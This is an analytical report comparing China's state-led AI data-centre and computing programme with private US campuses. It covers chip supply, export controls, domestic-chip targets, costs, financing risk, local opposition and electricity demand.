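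Nvidia's chips also do far more computing with the same electricity. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, by Epoch AI's estimates. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, draws roughly 130 kilowatts and has a rated 16-bit speed equal to about 180 H100s, or nearly 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt. This comparison slightly overstates Nvidia's advantage, because it leaves out the power used by the network between Nvidia's racks and because Horinger mostly has Huawei's older 910C chips. Even so, a Chinese operator probably needs two to three times as much electricity for the same computing, which is affordable only where power is cheap. At Horinger's ratio, the 7.7 million H100-equivalents that China must add to reach its 2030 target would need about 16 gigawatts of IT power.

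Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, mostly by fitting more silicon into each package. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but that won't reach the Ascend line until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made on a much denser process in 2028. A gap of about four years is therefore likely to persist through the current Five-Year Plan.

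### Linking more of them

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, over five times as many as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and will connect 8,192 chips. It will fill 128 racks and cover 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. About 1,200 Nvidia B300 chips would match the Atlas 950's rated 4-bit speed and fit in 17 of Nvidia's racks.

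The extra chips need extra switches and optical connections, which use power and fail from time to time. At this size Huawei also has to give up full-speed links between all the chips. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system, so data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared lines that may be congested. Huawei's figures imply that each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but the data may arrive at the far end at a much lower rate. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to determine how well the whole system performs.

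Clusters of many weak chips are better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent ones. These models send each piece of text to only a few of their many specialised parts. Engineers can spread the parts across the chips, and the messages between them are small. But programmers still have to arrange the work so that the heaviest traffic runs between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

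Huawei has announced even larger systems. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) describes one with more than 500,000 chips and another with more than a million. One 500,000-chip system would take a third of Huawei's production for 2026, so chip supply limits this strategy too.

### Restrictions from both governments

US policy on chip exports to China has changed direction several times since the first controls in 2022. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's weakened H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip with the same processor as the H100 and more memory. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping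 US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Beijing then became the larger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed staff in the following months to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences, but most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

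By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to late October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, the price would be only $4,000 per chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may record some of the sales elsewhere or later, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

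On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Congress was preparing to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Existing rules already block those sales, so the act would mainly stop the president from allowing them. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

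China's own limits on foreign chips became stricter over the same period. In August 2025 the government required data centres to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. In November *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Jakarta Post, described a requirement that new data centres with any state funding use only domestic AI chips. Regulators told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and said they would judge more advanced projects individually. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the rule could apply widely, but the two unnamed sources did not know whether it covered the whole country.

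In May 2026 Chinese authorities gave security approval to nine domestic AI chips. Approval makes it easier for state buyers to choose these chips, but it does not increase supply, because their makers compete for the same production lines at SMIC.

### Is 80 percent feasible?

The reported plan is to buy at least 80 percent of the state network's technology from domestic suppliers, a share China can reach simply by keeping foreign chips out. The plan would be looser than the November 2025 rule, which bars foreign AI chips from new state-funded projects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

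Forecasts of domestic suppliers' share of the whole Chinese market are also close to 80 percent. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that they will cover about 76 percent of demand by 2030, and its article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a more optimistic one. Private companies buy many of the foreign chips, so the state network could use a higher share of domestic chips than the market as a whole.

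The harder question is which chips count as domestic. Independent engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. If planners went by where the parts came from, much of Huawei's 2026 production would not count as domestic.

### Enough chips for 2030?

The capacity target requires about 7.7 million more H100-equivalents between mid-2026 and the end of 2030, or 1.7 million a year. Huawei will make about 880,000 in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at about 80 percent, which gives a national total of:

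880,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year

That is about 65 percent of what China needs per year on average. The table shows how much Chinese factories would add from July 2026 to December 2030 under different assumptions about output.

| Chinese output after 2026 | Added by the end of 2030 | Share of the 7.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Halves in 2027, then returns to 1.1 million a year | 4.4 million | 57% |
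| Stays at 1.1 million a year | 5.0 million | 64% |
| Grows 20% a year | 7.6 million | 99% |
| Grows 50% a year | 14.0 million | 181% |

Chip output could fall in 2027 because the foreign memory used in many of the 2026 chips is running out. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, according to Epoch AI. If China's memory industry then expands as quickly as optimists hope, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, more than the whole requirement. Growth of 20 percent a year therefore seems achievable over the full period, though much of it may come in the last two years. A national network due by 2028 would get relatively few of those chips.

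Replacing retired chips raises the requirement, while imports lower it. The H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would supply about 8 percent of the total. Higher prices would also reduce what the planned investment can buy. The Russian technology site CNews reported in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory became more expensive.

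The official total may also include more than recent Chinese production. It rose by about 1,400 EFLOPS, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, in the year to June 2026, but Chinese chipmakers probably produced only about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in that time. Foreign chips or MIIT counting more broadly could explain the difference, and either would let China reach the target with fewer domestic chips than the table suggests.

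China would still trail the United States if it reached the target. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, three times what China needs to add over four and a half years. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extreme of the estimate's uncertainty range.

### Where Chinese companies train

Chinese developers use domestic chips widely for inference but still prefer Nvidia's for their largest training runs. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from a large AI conference in Shanghai in July. People who work with Huawei's accelerators described them as about two generations behind the leading chips, and one called them "less than H100". They also complained about the engineering time needed to adapt a model to Huawei's chips. Graylin concluded that the most advanced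 training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips in other countries, which Chinese companies use through partners.

US rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but Chinese companies can often legally rent them in foreign-owned data centres abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Operators in Singapore said demand from Chinese companies had grown after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. The companies can train a model in Singapore or Malaysia, then run it on Chinese chips at home. Private data about Chinese users cannot leave the country, so any training that uses it has to take place in China.

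There are no public figures for the share of Chinese AI training done abroad. Accounts of it come mainly from unnamed company staff and data-centre operators, and developers have reasons to be discreet. But the sources agree that it is common among the leading companies. According to Triolo, Moonshot has also allegedly used Blackwell chips in South-East Asia.

Switching to domestic chips can be hard. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has since trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascends, so Huawei's chips can handle at least some serious training. This doesn't show that they are as fast or as cheap to use as Nvidia's, and Z.ai has more reason than most developers to accept the extra work, because the United States put it on an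 export blacklist in January 2025.

Triolo expects companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba to move to Chinese chips gradually, beginning with inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would move their main training runs only if the Ascend 950 proved reliable over long periods or their access to Nvidia became too risky. He thinks the first users of the new SuperPoDs will be Huawei, state-backed clouds, telecoms companies and laboratories that need an entirely Chinese system. These are also the likely users of the state-led network, so it could fill with domestic chips while developers continue to train the best-known Chinese models elsewhere.

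## How does the programme compare with private data centres in the United States?

The United States has a little over twice China's data-centre capacity and about seven times its AI computing. Its largest AI campus is about 12 times as powerful as China's largest. The US lead in spending falls somewhere between these ratios. Calling China's data centres "state" and American ones "private" overstates the difference in ownership, because the private companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among China's largest investors in AI data centres, and US governments support American ones with tax breaks and faster permits.

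The US spending figures below come from Fitzgerald (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* tracks investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The capacity totals come from Everlyn and colleagues and cover data centres for all uses. The sizes of the largest sites come from Epoch AI. Yuan are converted at about 6.8 to the dollar.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per year | $720–740 billion in 2026, four companies | About $118 billion, the NDRC's projected average for 2026–2030 | 6 |
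| Private investment, third quarter of 2026 | More than $210 billion, the same four | About $19 billion, Alibaba and Tencent | 11 |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW | More than 24 GW | 2.3 |
| AI computing, end of 2025 | About 14 million H100-equivalents | About 2 million | 7 |
| Largest documented AI site | Colossus 2: 1,246 MW of IT power; 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | VNET, Ulanqab: 221 MW; 123,000 | 6 by power, 12 by computing |

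The spending rows are the least exact. The American companies report worldwide totals that include more than data centres. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter. But the four-company total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders.

Trivium China compares $60 billion a year with $760 billion, a much larger ratio of nearly 13 to 1, but the Chinese figure covers only the reported state plan, while the American figure is private companies' spending. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $80 billion a year at that rate. Adding this to the state plan reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1, even without counting ByteDance's spending.

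The American lead in data-centre capacity is much smaller than the lead in computing, partly because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. If an American site gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, a lead of 2.3 to 1 in capacity becomes nearly 6 to 1 in computing. The rest of the difference could come from the share of each country's data centres that do AI work, which nobody has measured well. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 gigawatts of further Chinese capacity with planned opening dates and another 30 gigawatts of announced projects, but more buildings will not close the computing gap unless China also has better chips or many more chips.

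### Why published ratios range from 5 to 14

Published estimates differ mainly because they count different chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose figures Tao repeats, gave the United States 75 percent of computing and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. It covered only the large systems its researchers could find, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat such counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips have ended up since 2022. It gives the United States 72 percent and China about 10 percent, or roughly 7 to 1.

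The gap is wider when computing is counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while five American companies owned 71 percent. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, but the Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips, and the American companies keep some of their chips in other countries.

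Most of these Chinese shares can be reproduced from one set of numbers in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It adds up the chips Chinese companies get through every known route, including renting them abroad. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips included | Running total, H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies, plus Huawei's | 1.16 million | 6% |
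| Plus those of other Chinese designers | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented in other countries | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's estimate by ownership, and the third is close to its estimate by location. The last row is close to the 15 percent in the older dataset, but only by coincidence, because that dataset counted systems by location. The bottom two rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk's range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and its median for smuggled chips is 452,000, compared with Epoch AI's 660,000.

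Chips inside China are the relevant ones for judging the national computing network, because a Chinese ministry cannot dispatch work to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia. China's official total supports ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. The Data Administration's 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far below ChinaTalk's 1.82 million.

Rented chips matter more for judging Chinese developers. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant sites. This objection is weak, because during training the chips need fast connections to each other, not to the developer's office. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts.

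The gap has probably widened since the end of 2025. If American sites receive 72 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia should ship in 2026, they will gain about 17 million, while Chinese factories add about 1.1 million. The United States would then have roughly 31 million and China 3 million, or 10 to 1. This rough projection ignores Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would increase the American lead, and new smuggling, which would reduce it.

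According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China's official total for the end of 2025 was about the same. Colossus 2 alone now has two-thirds as much computing power as MIIT counted in all of China in June 2026.

The largest documented Chinese campus is also at least 21 months behind the largest US sites. Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on the largest sites. No documented Chinese site had reached that size by November 2026, while the size of the largest site on record had been doubling every seven months. A larger Chinese site could have escaped notice, because Epoch AI's directory covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September 2026. But it would need several times as many chips as VNET's to change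 the comparison much.

### Three American campuses

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips were running by October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The site had 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026 and has since grown to 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027.

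Much of the electricity comes from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, a few miles away across the state line. xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant there after opposition grew in Memphis, and Mississippi regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. At that point xAI had not yet raised the capital for the whole project. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, according to its stock-market filing.

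SpaceX now also rents chips to a competitor, Anthropic, which uses all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the same filing, as cited by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects. Three years of payments would come to $45 billion, close to the $49 billion that Epoch AI estimates the two sites had cost by the summer. But either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can rely on less than $4 billion of that $45 billion.

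Three companies split these roles at OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began in May 2024 and the first building was completed in September 2025. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November. The campus now has 824 megawatts of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $31 billion.

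The Abilene site has a 1-gigawatt substation and its own gas plant. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied to build the 360-megawatt plant five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, and Texas approved it in six days. OpenAI later pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. Even at one of the world's best-known AI sites, a developer may have to find another customer if a tenant changes its plans.

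Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, has a simpler structure, because Amazon owns the site and designs many of its own chips. It had 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, second to Colossus 2. It held the world record for computing power in June 2025, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and now has 818,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that the campus will reach 1,925 megawatts in 2028. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the site is in the territory of PJM, a large regional grid operator.

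Amazon can finance New Carlisle from its company-wide budget instead of finding investors for one campus, but that budget is under strain. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

### Power and cost for the same computing

Dividing a site's IT power by its H100-equivalents shows how much electrical capacity it needs for a given amount of computing. For Abilene:

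824 × 10^6 W ÷ 1.019 × 10^6 H100-equivalents ≈ 810 W

The table shows the same division for five sites and then for Epoch AI's estimates of their capital cost. The Colossus 2 figures are from August, the latest date with a matching cost. The New Carlisle cost is the site's current power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent | Capital cost per H100-equivalent |
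|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 W | $31,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 850 W | $32,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 W | $48,000 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1,800 W | $68,000 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 W | $79,000 |

VNET's campus needs more than twice as much power as Abilene for the same rated computing, and Horinger needs about 2.6 times as much. New Carlisle falls between the Chinese sites and the other two American ones. Colossus 2 and Abilene use Nvidia's B200 and B300, while New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, so the type of chip makes a large difference within the United States too.

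The cost figures are much less informative about China, because the standard rate makes any site with inefficient chips look expensive. Chinese builders may pay less per megawatt, and Everlyn and colleagues report construction costs in western China that are too low for Western builders to match.

A separate, rough comparison of chip prices also gives a difference of about 2.5 times. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 costs about $16,000 per H100-equivalent and Huawei's Ascend 950DT about $40,000. Cheap land and labour can offset only a little of that difference, because servers account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. China probably pays more for each unit of computing, but nobody has published the accounts of a large Chinese site that would confirm how much more.

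### Chinese private spending

Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and 166 billion over nine months, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Some of the money will take time to become working data centres. Tencent had prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing, according to a calculation in 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). The company expects these payments to stay near their peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

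Alibaba invested 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter and 67.8 billion in the one before. The total equals almost a third of the 380 billion yuan it had planned to spend over three years, but rising component prices explain part of the increase. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changing rules on computing around the world could lead the company to lower its long-term capacity and investment targets (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). He still expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

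ByteDance is private and publishes no comparable figure, but Everlyn and colleagues call it the largest spender. It rents nearly all its space, so its landlords pay for most of its buildings. A total that included both ByteDance's rent and the landlords' construction spending would count the same buildings twice.

The official totals are hard to reconcile with this spending. At their mid-2026 rate, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would invest about 540 billion yuan a year, two-thirds of the annual average that the NDRC projects for all of China's computing networks. The remaining 260 billion seems too little to cover ByteDance, the state carriers, the landlords and the long-distance lines. The NDRC may leave out some of the spending that private companies report, such as overseas data centres, offices and advance payments, or its projection may be too low.

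### Who loses if demand disappoints?

In the United States, shareholders bear the first losses, and they have begun to object. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its value in one day in October 2026 after weak results and heavy AI spending, and Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent. Microsoft's shares rose, so investors were not rejecting all AI spending. The four companies spending the most on AI still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

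Lenders and outside investors are taking on more of the risk of US data centres as technology companies' cash runs down. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined investment of five large American companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Meta will pay 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 investment, so it could not quickly cut spending if demand fell.

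In China, the risk is spread more widely between the public and private sectors. If the plan Bloomberg described goes ahead, the central government would bear much of the loss on data centres it financed with sovereign debt. State carriers and the banks that lend to them would share the loss, and local governments that gave land or subsidies could be left with idle sites, as some were in 2024 and 2025. Public owners can probably tolerate poor returns for longer than Amazon's shareholders. This is useful for a network built ahead of demand, but it also makes it easier to keep building data centres that nobody needs.

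Private Chinese investors face much the same risks as American ones. Tencent had negative free cash flow of 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, though it would have been positive without the advance payments for computing. Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion yuan, and it raised HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares. VNET's shares trade in New York, so people who buy them there bear some of the risk at Ulanqab.

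In both countries, whoever rents the chips usually chooses what runs on them, so ownership is a poor guide to the workload. Anthropic decides what runs at Colossus 1, even though its owner has a competing model, and ByteDance probably has similar freedom at VNET's campus. The state-led network would differ if officials gave some jobs priority, but a carrier that rents out a whole building has little control over the work inside.

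### Speed and local opposition

Each of these campuses opened in stages. The table measures them from land clearing, using Epoch AI's dates.

| Site | Time to first computing | Time to size shown | IT power | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 8 months | 16 months | 946 MW | About 60 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 16 months | 29 months | 824 MW | 28 MW |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 15 months | 20 months | 221 MW | 11 MW |
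| Huawei, Horinger | 20 months | 34 months | 170 MW | 5 MW |

The American sites have grown much faster, although China is commonly seen as the quicker builder. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese companies routinely deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months. That may well be true of an ordinary data centre, but a campus also needs chips and customers, and American developers have had more of both. Colossus 2 also had a head start because its developers began with an existing building.

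The fastest American sites are not typical either. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a major US project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, with faster progress in places such as Texas than in California. In the study's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, mostly in lost early revenue, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. The exact sums depend on assumptions about chip rental prices, but the comparison explains why xAI and OpenAI's partners were willing to build their own gas plants.

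Local opposition can cause such delays or send a project elsewhere. In Memphis, it changed where xAI put its turbines but did not stop the data centre. Lordstown, Ohio, has a Stargate site but has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed another Stargate site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Voters then turned against data centres. On 3 November 2026 the industry lost nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A local measure binds only one town or county, so a developer can often build elsewhere, and these votes are unlikely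 to stop the largest campuses already under construction. If such measures spread, however, developers will have fewer suitable sites with power available, and each move will delay construction.

Chinese residents have no comparable vote. Everlyn and colleagues say that builders in China largely avoid public protests, although the lack of reported protests is weak evidence that nearby residents are content. The more important obstacle is officials, who can refuse approval or tell a company to build elsewhere. A US developer with federal support can still lose a town vote, while a Chinese project backed by both central and local officials probably faces little further resistance.

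### Public support outside China

The US government has also helped private builders. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which told agencies to speed up environmental reviews, make federal land available and offer financial support to large projects. Companies can also deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income immediately instead of over several years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value that tax break at $61 million for a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with $338 million for typical state incentives. Together these come to about 4 percent of the data centre's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion.

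These measures make a data centre cheaper or faster to build once a company has decided to go ahead. They do not set a national capacity target or divide the country into hub regions. The largest federal intervention may be the export controls, which limit the hardware that Chinese data centres can use and do not fund American ones.

The European Union has tried another form of public backing through its AI gigafactories programme, which invites groups of companies and public bodies to propose large computing sites that the EU would then support. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the month Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. The Commission later postponed the call, and no construction had begun by June 2026,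 according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing, and all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less than New Carlisle. China's programme has moved faster partly because the state carriers and private companies were already building when ministries set their targets, whereas the Commission has to attract builders first.

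## What does the programme mean for electricity?

Electricity is unlikely to stop China from reaching its 2030 computing target, though shortages already slow building in some places. Data centres are forecast to use 2 to 6 percent of China's electricity in 2030, compared with roughly 10 percent in the United States. New data centres in the hub regions must get 80 percent of their power from renewables, but operators can meet much of that requirement by buying certificates. Coal still powers many of the machines when the wind drops.

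### How much electricity?

A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), each of which is a billion kilowatt-hours:

1 GW × 8,760 h = 8.76 TWh

China used 10,400 TWh in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), so one such site would add less than a tenth of a percent. For the United States, IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects growth of close to 2 percent a year, or about 420 TWh by 2030. That implies that the country now uses about 4,000 TWh:

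420 ÷ (1.02^5 − 1) ≈ 4,000 TWh

The same site would add about 0.2 percent to American demand.

The highest 2030 forecast for China's data centres is almost three times the lowest. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the consultancy Rystad Energy, gives the lowest. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports a slightly higher forecast from the energy research company BloombergNEF. Forecasts from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in IET's *China data centres to use nearly three times UK total electricity*, and from China's National Energy Administration, reported on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, are far higher. The American figure is a 2025 IEA projection cited in Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*.

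| Forecast for 2030 | Data-centre use | Average power | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Rystad Energy | 289 TWh | 33 GW | 2.3% |
| China, BloombergNEF | 329 TWh | 38 GW | 2.4% |
| China, Wood Mackenzie | 774 TWh | 88 GW | About 6% |
| China, National Energy Administration | 800 TWh | 91 GW | About 6% |
| United States, IEA | 425 TWh | 49 GW | About 10% |

Different starting points explain only a little of the spread. The Energy Administration counted 170 TWh in 2025, while the two low forecasts start from about 130 TWh. The forecasts differ mainly in assumed growth. Rystad includes only announced projects and expects more to follow. The Energy Administration's forecast requires growth of 36 percent a year, close to the 39.5 percent it reports for the hub regions over the past three years.

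The official capacity target fits the low forecasts better. Meeting it at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus would require about 16 gigawatts of new IT power. With cooling included and average use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, that would consume 100 to 135 TWh a year. Adding this to the 170 TWh used in 2025 gives around 270 to 305 TWh, before any growth in ordinary data centres. The extra 630 TWh that the Energy Administration forecasts would run about five times as many chips as the target requires. The agency may expect China to overshoot the target, or it may be counting more kinds of computing. Officials who plan power supply also have a reason to guess high, because a shortage does more damage than a surplus.

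Even the high forecasts for data centres look manageable next to the growth in China's other electricity demand. The IEA expects China to add 2,600 TWh of demand by 2030, an average of 520 TWh a year. BloombergNEF's forecast for all Chinese data centres in 2030 equals less than eight months of that growth. Data centres would account for about 8 percent of China's new demand under BloombergNEF's forecast and 24 percent under the Energy Administration's. The IEA expects them to account for half of new demand in the United States.

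National totals can hide local shortages. In some parts of China, the grid connection takes longer to build than the data centre, according to The Star. Selvaraju and colleagues report that VNET, Huawei and ByteDance have secured around 10 gigawatts of projects in and around Ulanqab, where data centres now use about 0.9 gigawatts on average. If all these projects opened, they would use roughly a fifth of BloombergNEF's national total for 2030, so many will probably open after 2030 or not at all. Demand is also still growing on the coast, where Guangdong's 307 data centres used 18 percent more electricity in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier.

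### Why build in Inner Mongolia?

A grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, so when wind and solar farms produce more than local customers can use and the lines to other provinces are full, operators tell the farms to cut their output. The lost electricity is called curtailment. China had 1,840 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity at the end of 2025, or 47 percent of its total generating capacity, and curtailment rose back above 5 percent in some western regions that year, according to Li's *1360 号文与我国新能源消纳政策的系统性升级*. Inner Mongolia has about 57 percent of China's wind potential and 21 percent of its solar potential, according to AlCircle's *China builds a green energy backbone across industry, AI and fuels*.

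Planners can deal with this surplus by building long-distance power lines to the coast or by putting customers next to the wind farms. Data centres suit the second approach because their output is easy to transmit. A thousand-word chatbot answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a 100-gigabit channel could carry around two million of them a second. Sending a gigawatt of electricity to the coast takes a high-voltage line, which loses some of the power on the way.

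Power in Hohhot, the regional capital, costs about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to a promotional release from the city cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. The city's average temperature is about 7 degrees, and the release says outdoor air can cool the machines on more than 200 days a year, cutting cooling costs by over 20 percent. China Mobile's computing centre there spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025, more than 70 percent of its operating expenses. At the city's quoted price, that sum would buy about 800 million kilowatt-hours, an average draw of 92 megawatts over the year.

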